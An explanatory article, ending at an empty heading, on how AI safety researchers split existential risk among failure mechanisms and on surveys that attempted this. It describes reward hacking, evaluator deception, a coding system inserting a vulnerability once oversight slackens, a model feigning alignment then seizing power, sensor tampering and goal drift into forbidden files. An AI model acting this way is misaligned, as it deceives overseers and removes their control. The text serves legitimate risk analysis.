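# How researchers divide AI risk among misalignment, deception, misuse and other failure mechanisms

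## What does it mean to divide AI risk among failure mechanisms?

AI risk usually means the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes serious, lasting harm. Many researchers estimate the probability of its worst form, an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A single probability doesn't show how the catastrophe would happen. A system might pursue a goal that nobody meant to give it, or a terrorist group might use an obedient system to design a pathogen, and precautions against one may do little against the other. These are examples of failure mechanisms, the processes by which an AI system or the people using it could cause serious harm. Dividing the risk means estimating how much of the total comes from each mechanism. Researchers usually do this with threat models, which describe step by step how a mechanism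 could lead to a harmful outcome. Some surveys call them risk scenarios.

Until about 2016 there was little to divide, because discussion of AI risk centred on one scenario, which most readers took from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In it, the capabilities of a single AI system jump suddenly, its goals turn out to be hostile to human interests, and nobody can stop it. Early formal work, such as *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), modelled the routes to such a disaster. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) listed several alternatives. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had dropped the sudden jump and argued that misaligned systems could push human values aside gradually as they spread through the economy. Other writers pointed to misuse, war between great powers, and competition that erodes values, none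 of which depends on a misaligned system. Adamczewski noted that these newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one.

### The mechanisms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The term covers several of the mechanisms below, which are ways a system can become misaligned or act on those aims.

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, happens when a system scores well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it. The learning algorithm worked correctly, but the reward was flawed. Replacing a written rule with human judgement does not remove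 the problem. Another agent, which had to grasp an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded.

In goal misgeneralization, a system learns the wrong goal even though its feedback is correct, then competently pursues that goal in new situations. The usual example is a game-playing agent that had to collect a coin (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The coin was always in the same place during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and used its skills to reach the old spot. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes competence part of the definition, so a system that merely breaks down in unfamiliar surroundings does not qualify.

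Deceptive alignment, or scheming, occurs when a misaligned system behaves well in training or under observation in order to pursue its own aims later. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) imagine a code-writing system that is rewarded when programmers deploy its changes. It learns to pursue deployment instead of good code, and once its developers relax their oversight, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code unchecked. Under their strict definition, the system must have a long-term goal that differs from the intended one, know that it differs, and deliberately disempower people to reach it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies "deceptive alignment" to any misalignment that is hard to detect because the system at first appears benign. A forecaster who uses this broader definition should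 attribute a larger share of the risk to deceptive alignment.

Value drift is a gradual change in the aims a system acts on, over long use, further training or successive generations. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift and give the example of a coding agent that has permission to edit a few files but slowly expands its work into forbidden directories. They also worry that means can become ends, as when an agent that needed money for some purpose adopts making money as its permanent objective. In agents with long-term memory, drift can build up over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly at any one step, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Drift can also pass between systems. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that newer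 models in a simulated trading job mostly held to their goal under pressure, but many drifted when they continued the work of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Each of these trading experiments covers a single long task, so applying their results to drift across years of retraining is an extrapolation.

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, as when a hacker uses one to attack critical infrastructure. The system may be doing exactly what its user asks. The DeepMind paper also requires the harm to go against the developer's intent. This excludes cases where a government or company builds a system for a harmful purpose. The size of the category depends a good deal on whether such cases count.

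Structural risk is harm that arises from competition, incentives or many interacting systems, with no single faulty system or malicious user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the example of AI that makes it easier to find a rival's nuclear missiles and submarines. A state that fears losing its deterrent comes under pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if its motives are defensive and all its machines work properly. They consider misuse or accident a fair description if a change in one person's behaviour would have removed much of the danger, and call the cause structural if the danger would have stayed about the same.

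### Cause, path and outcome

Lists of mechanisms often mix causes, paths and outcomes. The cause is what first went wrong, the path is how that fault grew into large-scale harm, and the outcome is the state of the world at the end. The code-writing system's reward was a poor stand-in for good code, which is a cause. The system behaved well until it had more permissions, which is part of a path. A far more capable version might lead to AI takeover, an outcome in which AI systems that do not share human values control the future. If a questionnaire offered specification gaming, deceptive alignment and AI takeover as alternatives, respondents would have to choose between parts of the same scenario.

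Deceptive alignment is the hardest mechanism to fit into such a division, because other mechanisms on the list contribute to it. According to Shah and colleagues, producing a deceptively aligned system requires specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and a gain in capability, particularly the ability to plan towards a goal. If someone assigns 20% to specification gaming and 30% to deceptive alignment, it is therefore hard to say what those percentages divide.

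The same outcome can have different causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a system could undermine human control because it is misaligned or because someone instructed it to, whether out of malice or a belief that humans should have less control. One cause can also lead to harm in different ways. Systems that game their objectives might seek power, or thousands of them, each optimizing a crude business metric, might together run an economy that people can no longer control, without any single system planning it.

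The label also depends on how far back one traces the causes of a harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complain that discussions of misuse and accidents tend to stop at the last step before the harm. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was an accident if one looks only at the last step, but also a structural failure if one includes the pressures on the engineers. Both descriptions are true, so a list that contains both categories needs a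 rule for assigning such cases.

### Three kinds of number

When researchers attach figures to mechanisms, the figures come in three forms that look alike on the page.

An unconditional probability is the chance that a given mechanism will cause a catastrophe, usually by some date. This is different from the chance that the mechanism occurs at all. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, so it certainly occurs, but people disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

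A conditional share starts from the other end. It supposes that a catastrophe has happened and gives the probability that a particular mechanism was responsible. Multiplying the share by the total risk turns it into an unconditional probability:

P(catastrophe through the mechanism) = P(catastrophe) × P(mechanism responsible, given catastrophe)

If someone puts the total risk at 20% and the share from misuse at 30%, the probability of a catastrophe through misuse is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%. The share alone doesn't show how large the danger is. A colleague who also gives misuse 30% but puts the total risk at 2% would put the chance of a misuse catastrophe at only 0.6%.

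The multiplication is safe for a single mechanism, but a full set of mechanisms can cause problems. Suppose a researcher has given only an unconditional probability for each mechanism, and a reader wants to turn these figures into shares. The reader can divide each figure by their sum, but that sum is the right total only if every catastrophe is counted exactly once. The mechanisms must therefore form a partition, which is a list of options that do not overlap and leave nothing out, so that their probabilities add up to 100%.

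Many lists of AI risks have categories that overlap or leave gaps. Shah and colleagues state that their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help steal its own weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), which is both misalignment and misuse. Such overlap doesn't stop them from grouping dangers that call for similar remedies, which is their purpose, but it would prevent dividing the total risk into separate shares. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar point within misalignment, where developers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalize it badly as well. Gaps are as common as overlaps. In the forum debate *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (x-risk is short for existential risk), one participant put negligent but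 unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse, while another replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. An "other" category closes a gap, but overlap requires a rule for mixed cases, and the shares will depend on that rule.

Even when the categories cover every risk without overlapping, one category's share of the total can change while its probability stays the same. For example, if the risk is 6% from misuse and 14% from everything else, everything else makes up 70% of the total. If new evidence raises the risk from misuse to 16% and changes nothing else, the total rises to 30% and the share from everything else falls to 47%.

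The last kind of number is a chain of conditional probabilities. The best-known example is in Carlsmith (2021). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks a single threat model into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have come true. The threat model concerns systems with advanced capabilities that make plans and understand how gaining power would affect them and the world.

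| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended, high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
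| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product, about 5%, is an unconditional probability for one mechanism, and in May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%. He acknowledges several weaknesses in the method. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, so they may treat the steps as less connected than they are. They also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the answer. And the product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build the systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. But Carlsmith also observes that a direct guess at the conclusion can hide how many things have to go wrong.

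A chain breaks one mechanism into steps and doesn't compare it with any other. To get shares from chains, someone has to build one for each mechanism and compare the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts how nuclear engineers have done something like this since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. A fault tree begins with the disaster and works backwards through gates. An AND gate joins events that must all occur, much like the steps of a chain, and an OR gate joins alternative routes to the same failure, much like rival mechanisms. The method assumes that engineers can identify the ways of failing in advance, which is roughly true of a reactor. That assumption fits general-purpose AI in open-ended surroundings poorly, so probabilities for AI mechanisms depend much more on judgement.

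### Why divide the risk at all

The most practical reason to divide AI risk is to choose what to work on. Someone who expects misuse to dominate would fund security around model weights, limits on access and monitoring of users, while someone who expects misalignment to dominate would fund better training and oversight. These efforts can conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably follows its user will also follow a malicious one. If they are right, a funder needs some view of how the risk is split to tell whether a given technique lowers the total. Scenarios without numbers don't help much with this, and Jackson and colleagues find that most work on catastrophic AI risk still relies on them, which makes it difficult to rank precautions or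 set thresholds.

Dividing the risk also shows where people disagree. Two researchers who both put the risk at 10% may be worried about different things, one about scheming machines and the other about engineered pandemics. A division can also show when someone has dismissed the whole risk after rejecting only one mechanism. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people dismiss existential risk from AI because they find a rogue artificial superintelligence (ASI) implausible, and that the more basic danger is the power such technology would make available to anyone.

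Researchers also divide AI risk in the hope of turning a vague worry into claims that evidence can bear on. Carlsmith prefers rough numbers to phrases like "significant risk" because they make disagreement more productive, but concedes that the six premises are too loosely worded for a prediction market. Narrower claims are easier to test. Shah and colleagues, for example, break down deceptive alignment and are least sure about goal misgeneralization that yields undesirable long-term goals. They rate it anywhere from very unlikely to plausible, and in April 2025 they had not yet observed a case. An experiment that produced one would be a reason to raise the estimate for deceptive alignment, but not to change the estimate for a misuse catastrophe. Misuse would then make up a smaller share of a larger total.

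## Do researchers agree on what the separate mechanisms are?

Researchers agree fairly well on which mechanisms exist, but much less on where one ends and another begins. Some sort risks by what went wrong in training, some by who meant to do harm, and others by the kind of damage or the likely remedy. Two researchers can therefore put the same scenario in different categories even if they agree on how likely it is.

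### DeepMind's review of threat models

In November 2022, eight researchers on DeepMind's safety team published *Threat Model Literature Review*, which covers ten accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They sorted the accounts by technical cause and by the path from that cause to the catastrophe. They left out scenarios where the main problem is poor human decisions about how to use AI, so the scheme doesn't cover misuse.

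The team distinguished the two technical causes, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, by the feedback a system receives in training. They defined good feedback as feedback that rewards exactly the outputs a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. A failure counts as specification gaming if any of the feedback on the training data was bad. The team admitted that this rule is awkward, because one bad rating among a huge number is enough, even if it made no difference. Both causes can occur in the same scenario.

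The team also distinguished two paths. In misaligned power-seeking, a system with an unintended goal gathers power because power gives it more ways to achieve that goal. In the other path, the harm comes from complicated interactions between many systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop. The ten accounts, which the team labelled by author, fall into the grid like this:

| Technical cause | Path: misaligned power-seeking | Path: interaction of multiple systems |
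|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Cohen and colleagues | Critch; Christiano's first scenario |
| Both | Carlsmith; Christiano's second scenario; Cotra; Ngo; Shah | none |
| Goal misgeneralization | Soares; Hubinger | none |

Ajeya Cotra describes how the two causes can combine. A company trains a model called Alex on many tasks, using human ratings of how competent and safe it appears. Alex becomes a capable planner with long-term goals, and learns how its evaluators think and that it is a model in training. While people remain in control, it behaves well but deceives its evaluators where necessary, because this earns the most reward. When their control slips, it takes power. Its goal by then might be reward itself or something else it picked up in training, but either would give it a reason to stop people from interfering.

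In Andrew Critch's account, at the other corner of the grid, the harm comes from competition between companies rather than from a scheming machine. Companies automate one kind of job after another because those that refuse lose out to competitors. Eventually a web of automated firms produces cheap goods by methods that neither boards nor regulators understand. The firms use up resources that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water. Which firm automates first makes little difference, because competition pushes any set of firms towards the same result.

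Some of the placements were judgement calls. The team found it unclear whether Nate Soares's scenario also involved specification gaming. In Christiano's first scenario, society pursues goals that are easy to measure until human values no longer shape its course. His later comments suggested that he imagined the systems seeking power as well, but the team analysed a version without power-seeking, partly because that made it most different from the other accounts. Critch's is therefore the only account that clearly belongs in the right-hand column. According to the team, the five threat models in the "both" row would still hold if one of the two causes were absent, so a probability assigned to that row would not mean that the catastrophe needed both.

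### The consensus model and its critics

The team then asked which threat model would most likely be responsible if misaligned AI caused an existential catastrophe. It answered that specification gaming and goal misgeneralization would together produce a misaligned system that predicts the results of possible plans and picks the one that does best by its own measure. In this model, the system seeks power, and it deceives its human operators because they might stop it. Cotra's was the closest match among published accounts.

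A commenter objected that this story is more complicated than it needs to be. Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces whatever they rate highly. This rewards answers that fool the raters, whether or not the model plans to deceive them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The commenter argued that ordinary specification gaming leads most naturally to Christiano's first scenario, and that a story with fewer assumptions is more likely.

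One of the review's authors, speaking personally, replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which helps nobody. The author thought a detail was worth adding if a catastrophe would probably involve it and it suggested a remedy, and that explicit deception met both conditions. If a system knows that it is doing something its designers did not intend, researchers can look for ways to get that knowledge out of it. The author put the odds at perhaps 20 to 1, or about 95%, that an existential catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception.

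Another participant asked why deception without a drive for power would threaten everyone, since a model with only a tendency to mislead people would mislead some of them and do nothing more. The commenter replied that companies would hand much of the economy to AI because it is profitable. Competition would then favour systems that gain influence by deceiving people, since these would tend to earn more, even if no system planned a takeover. The participant accepted that, under the wrong social conditions, specification gaming could be the only technical cause of a catastrophe.

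The 95% depends heavily on what counts as explicit deception. The commenter pointed out that people often deceive others by first deceiving themselves, and expected training to produce similar habits in AI, without any thought of deception that an overseer could find. The author then suggested a wider definition, under which deception is explicit if the system at some point computes a reason why the deceptive action is better. Some of the commenter's cases would meet that definition and so count towards the 95%. Part of the disagreement was therefore about what to call explicit deception, not about the danger.

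Philosophers have disputed a different step in the consensus model. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that some goal misgeneralization will occur and escape detection, but denies that anyone has shown it will become catastrophic. The known examples are mild, and many involve very simple systems, such as an agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. The paper adds that any current language model could explain why that is a mistake. This argument is weak against deceptive alignment, because a deceptively aligned system can by definition distinguish its own goal from the intended one. The shortage of serious examples is a better objection, and the DeepMind team has also acknowledged it.

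The team still holds the core of its model. Shah and colleagues (2025) base their account of deceptive alignment, the risk that concerns them most, on the same two causes. They think the planning ability that deceptive alignment also requires is very likely to arise. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar still called the 2025 paper the best statement of the team's overall vision. One team member has separately endorsed the 2022 grid and the consensus model, but is unsure whether large language models will become goal-directed enough for the deceptive part. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, said in an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025 that catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely. His view is compatible with the consensus model, which describes how such a catastrophe would probably happen if it happened at all.

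### One scenario in two boxes

People can disagree about where a scenario belongs in the grid even when they agree on what happens in it. Michael Cohen and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for keeping a room at a certain temperature and observes the reward through a thermometer. Everything the agent has experienced is consistent with the reward depending on either the room's temperature or the number the thermometer shows. A sufficiently advanced agent experiments to find out which is true, learns that the reward depends on the number, and tampers with the thermometer. Cohen and colleagues think an advanced agent would probably cause a catastrophe this way, although the DeepMind team found their argument that it would end in catastrophe rather weak.

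The DeepMind team classified the scenario as specification gaming, but a researcher who later compiled a cheat sheet of the same threat models thought it looked more like goal misgeneralization. Both classifications are reasonable. It fits specification gaming because the designers wanted a warm room but tied the reward to a thermometer reading, and the agent exploited the difference. It also fits goal misgeneralization because every reward was correct as long as the thermometer was accurate. Two goals therefore fitted the agent's training equally well, and it settled on the wrong one.

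Under the team's rule about feedback, the classification depends on when the tampering happens. If the agent tampers during training, the false reading rewards a bad action, so the feedback is bad and the failure is specification gaming. If it waits until after training, the feedback was good throughout and the failure is goal misgeneralization. Someone who attributes 10% of the risk to this scenario could therefore move that whole share from one mechanism to the other by changing the timing, which has little bearing on the danger.

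*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, draws the line differently, separating reward hacking from goal misgeneralization by whether the system has adopted the flawed objective as its own. A student who copies homework for a good grade is reward hacking, while one who has come to care about getting an A+ and cheats in the final exam to get it shows goal misgeneralization. The code-writing system described earlier came to value deployment for its own sake, so by this test it is a case of goal misgeneralization. By the 2022 rule it is at least partly specification gaming, because its developers rewarded it for deploying code with subtle faults.

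The cheat sheet also added social causes, which the DeepMind grid omits. Its compiler had expected the technical problem to matter most, but competitive pressure was the factor cited most often. Most of the accounts assume that society fails to slow down or agree on safeguards. Cotra's scenario, for instance, assumes that companies race to build powerful models and take only the most basic precautions. It is grouped with the technical failures, but could reasonably be classed as a structural risk too.

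### The MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the broadest attempt to bring the lists together. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. The researchers started with published classifications and revised them until the collected risks fitted. Some of the existing frameworks dealt with how a risk arises and others with the harm that results. The researchers could not merge the two types into one list, so they built two taxonomies.

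Their Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains are:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

In this list, misuse has its own domain with three subdomains, but the mechanisms in the DeepMind grid share a single subdomain called "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". According to its description, such conflicts can begin through reward hacking or goal misgeneralization, and the system might then use deception. Structural risk is spread across several subdomains, including competitive dynamics, governance failure and multi-agent risks. A survey based on this list could compare misuse with misalignment, but could not show how respondents divide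 misalignment itself. A later Delphi study, a method that questions experts over several rounds, used the list to collect judgments.

The Causal Taxonomy comes closer to describing mechanisms. It classifies harms by who caused them, whether they were intended, and whether they arose before or after the system's deployment. Each of these three criteria also has an "other" option.

| Question | Answers, as shares of the classified risks |
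|---|---|
| Who caused it? | AI system 42%, humans 38%, other 21% |
| Was it intended? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, the rest other |
| When did it arise? | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

These figures are shares of entries in a catalogue, not probabilities. A risk that many frameworks split into several entries gets a large percentage even if it is unlikely or mild. In an earlier version of the work, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), exposure to toxic content made up 8% of the entries, while cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm together made up 5% and competitive dynamics only 1%. These shares don't show that toxic content is the greater threat to humanity. Slattery and colleagues note that the repository does not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact.

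The repository is better evidence of how little the existing lists have in common. Frameworks cover an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, ranging from 1 to 20. Only 7% include multi-agent risks, although Critch's scenario depends on interactions among multiple agents. A forecaster who starts from a typical framework will probably leave out mechanisms that other researchers take seriously.

Each domain's share of the risks also depends on how the researchers sorted them. Many risks belong in more than one domain, but the researchers assigned each to the one they judged most relevant. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could count as misinformation or as misuse. One person coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

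### DeepMind's four areas

In 2025 the DeepMind team used a wider scheme that includes misuse. Shah and colleagues divide severe risks by what drives them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment. Mistakes involve no adversary, and the system does harm because the world is complicated and it fails to predict the results of its actions. In structural risks, no single person or system is at fault.

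The boundary between misalignment and mistakes depends on what a machine can be said to know. The paper defines this broadly. A system "knows" why its output is harmful if the reason lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it, even if it can't put the reason into words. On this definition, a lending model that rejects minority applicants because of a learned bias is misaligned. A chatbot that jokes about death to someone at a funeral, without having been told where they are, has made a mistake. Google DeepMind (2025) gave a looser definition when it announced the paper, calling a system misaligned when it pursues a goal different from human intentions. Someone who read only the announcement might not count the lending model as misaligned, because it has no obvious goal of its own.

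The team describes all four areas but concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It thinks mistakes are significantly less likely than either to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering works well against them. It treats structural risks as out of scope because addressing them requires new norms and institutions, which an AI developer can't easily supply. Only the first reason is a judgement about probability, so the paper's neglect of structural risks doesn't imply that they make up a small share of the total risk. The paper also postpones goal drift to future work, so it gives no estimate of value drift's share.

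Critch's scenario of a web of automated firms shows how much the team's categories changed in three years. The 2022 grid lists specification gaming as the scenario's technical cause. The 2025 paper places this kind of gradual loss of control under structural risks and cites Critch's work there. A survey based on the grid would count the scenario as misalignment, while one based on the 2025 paper's four areas would count it as a structural risk.

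### Is misuse separate from misalignment?

Nearly every list at least separates misuse from misalignment. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed dropping that distinction too. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) argued that it made sense while AI systems were tools, but that misusing an agent will mean telling it to carry out a task by itself. An agent following a criminal's instructions may then look much like one pursuing its own aims.

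Ngo argues on technical grounds that misuse and misalignment call for much of the same work. Developers have to monitor users for misuse and models for misalignment, and they can use many of the same tools for both. Detecting a deceptively aligned model is similar to detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted to change a model's behaviour, because in both cases certain inputs make the model act in a radically different way. Secret messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, except that the sender is an AI system.

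Ngo also argued that the usual labels hide differences that matter for policy. For example, states have built most of the worst bioweapons, and will have powerful AI whether or not anyone releases it openly. Yet people often treat bioweapons as a misuse problem in which terrorists exploit openly released models, and so favour restricting those models. If states are the main worry, open models might even help the defenders. Ngo would replace both labels with "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. The coalition's size and power would then matter, rather than whether a person or a machine leads it.

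Katja Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (AI Impacts, 2020) defines misuse as a bad outcome that the people involved wanted, and misalignment as one that the AI wanted but its creators did not. In her example, Bob can have a very successful business if he uses an AI system with values of its own, but in exchange the AI gets the future and the rest of the world loses. This outcome requires both that Bob is willing to accept the exchange and that the AI is misaligned. Grace regards this as a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, not a strange exception. The *accident vs misuse* debate produced a similar complaint, that neither label fits people who knowingly accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

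Ngo's approach doesn't require deciding whether Bob or the AI is to blame. But it does require judging whether they are seizing power illegitimately, and Bob may simply be running a lawful business. Excluding lawful conduct from the category would leave out one of the more plausible ways for humans and AIs to do damage together, but including it would make the category very broad.

The distinction between misuse and misalignment also still matters for remedies. Ngo is persuasive that the same monitoring tools can address both, but alignment training does not work equally well against both. An aligned system would have prevented Bob's disaster, which required the AI's own values as well as Bob's selfishness, but it would not stop a terrorist. For choosing remedies, it is better to record Bob's case as a combination of misuse and misalignment than as only one of them or as part of a larger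 category.

### What a list needs before it can carry numbers

For forecasters to assign probabilities to a list of mechanisms, its entries should all be answers to the same question, and it needs a place for combinations. The 2022 grid comes closest to meeting these requirements. It separates causes from paths, and its "both" row gives someone who finds Cotra's story convincing a single place to put the whole probability. Without that row, they would have to split it arbitrarily between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. The grid would still need places for misuse, structural causes and anything nobody has thought of. Forecasters should also be able to assign probability to its two empty boxes, since the team regarded them as possible gaps in the literature, not as impossible scenarios.

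When the MIT taxonomy classifies harms by who caused them, its "other" category includes both harms that arise from humans and AI together and cases where the source doesn't make the cause clear. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but a forecaster would need to separate the two, because only the first describes how a harm comes about.

The list also needs a sorting rule that different people apply in the same way. Researchers could test this easily by asking people who had no part in writing the list to sort a dozen scenarios, including Cohen's thermometer and Bob's business, and comparing their answers. Slattery and colleagues ran a similar check when choosing which documents to include, and two screeners agreed on 21 of 23. Slattery and colleagues also recommend testing the categories with outside coders. Without such a test, two forecasters who expect the same events can report very different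 shares for goal misgeneralization only because they classify those events differently.

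## What did AI safety researchers answer when asked to divide the risk?

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett approached 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations for their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), and 75 responded. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability that each of five scenarios, or some other scenario, was responsible. The median estimates for the five scenarios were nearly equal, and the median for "other" was higher than any of them, but individual researchers disagreed sharply.

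### The scenarios on the list

Clarke and colleagues picked the scenarios that had featured most in earlier discussions. One was the classic story from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Two came from an essay by Christiano and are the same two scenarios that the DeepMind team later placed in its grid. The descriptions ran roughly as follows:

| Scenario | What happens | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
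| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what people value | Nothing stated |
| Influence-seeking (Christiano's second scenario) | Training accidentally makes several AIs seek influence. Once capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future | Nothing stated |
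| Easy-to-measure goals (Christiano's first scenario) | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of those people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future | Cases where either scenario above also occurs |
| War | Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, whose deliberate actions cause the catastrophe | Catastrophes that would have happened without the developments in AI |
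| Misuse | One or more actors cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI | Misuse in a war that would not have happened without developments in AI |

Scott Alexander's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) illustrates the scenario about easy-to-measure goals with a robot police officer programmed to reduce the crime rate. The robot might make crimes harder to report, then deceive everyone involved so that nobody closes the loophole. In the influence-seeking scenario, many AIs may behave well, like Cotra's Alex, then switch to their real goals at once if something weakens human control.

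The exclusions in the last column reduce the overlap between scenarios but don't eliminate it. For example, if a dictator used AI systems that optimize a crude measure of loyalty to crush dissent, no clause determines whether that would count as misuse or as a case of easy-to-measure goals. Several respondents pointed out that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive. Clarke and colleagues had tested the questions on about ten people beforehand, but the testers disagreed about whether the scenarios should be exclusive.

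The "other" option was meant to fill the large gaps left by the named scenarios. A single hostile system that gained power slowly would not fit "Superintelligence", which requires a quick rise, or the influence-seeking scenario, which requires several AIs. The survey also defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this includes a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if a well-designed AI would have prevented the war. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had intended to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions. A respondent who read the definition this way would have had to put such a war under "other", because the survey's war scenario requires AI to have contributed.

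### Level medians, uneven opinions

| | Each of the five scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% to 12.5% | 20% |
| Mean | 15% to 18% | 25% |

These figures could come from a field that finds every scenario about equally likely, or from one whose members each favour a different scenario. Suppose three researchers divide the risk among three mechanisms, and each has a different favourite:

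| | Mechanism A | Mechanism B | Mechanism C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Researcher 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Researcher 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Mean | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |

The medians are identical, although no researcher thinks the mechanisms are equally likely. They add up to only 30%, because a median doesn't depend on how far the highest answers are above the middle one.

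The researchers were far from agreement, but they disagreed much less than if they had split evenly into six camps, each completely certain of a different option. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and a quarter were at or above 20%. The answers for that scenario were on average 13 percentage points from their mean. Clarke and colleagues calculated that this distance would have been about 28 points with six such camps.

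Clarke and colleagues also report that 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% gave 10% or less to at least three. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because six options that share 100% average about 17% each, and even a mild preference for some can push others to 10% or less. The number of options can itself affect the answers.

The survey's medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%. Medians need not add up to 100%, even when each person's answers do. Clarke and colleagues also asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the figures for different scenarios come from somewhat different groups of people. For that reason, the means need not add up to exactly 100% either, and the published ranges allow a total of up to 115%. Rescaling either set of figures to 100% would not recover how a typical researcher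 divided the risk.

Respondents had little confidence in their own answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers selected at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die). They didn't fall into obvious schools of thought, since their answers for different scenarios were at most weakly correlated. According to Alexander, people in policy worried slightly more about war and misuse, while technical people worried slightly more about failures of optimization. He put the difference at around 10% versus 15%, based on graphs in the unpublished full paper, so professional background explains only part of the disagreement.

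An average of shares also counts every respondent equally, however high they think the risk is. Respondents' estimates of the total risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Suppose one researcher puts the total at 50% and attributes all of it to misalignment, while another puts it at 1% and attributes all of it to misuse. Misalignment and misuse would each get an average share of 50%, but the average probability would be 25% for a misalignment catastrophe and 0.5% for a misuse catastrophe. The published summary doesn't link respondents' shares to their totals, so readers can't tell from it whether the most worried researchers attributed more of the risk to particular scenarios.

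### How much went to misaligned AI?

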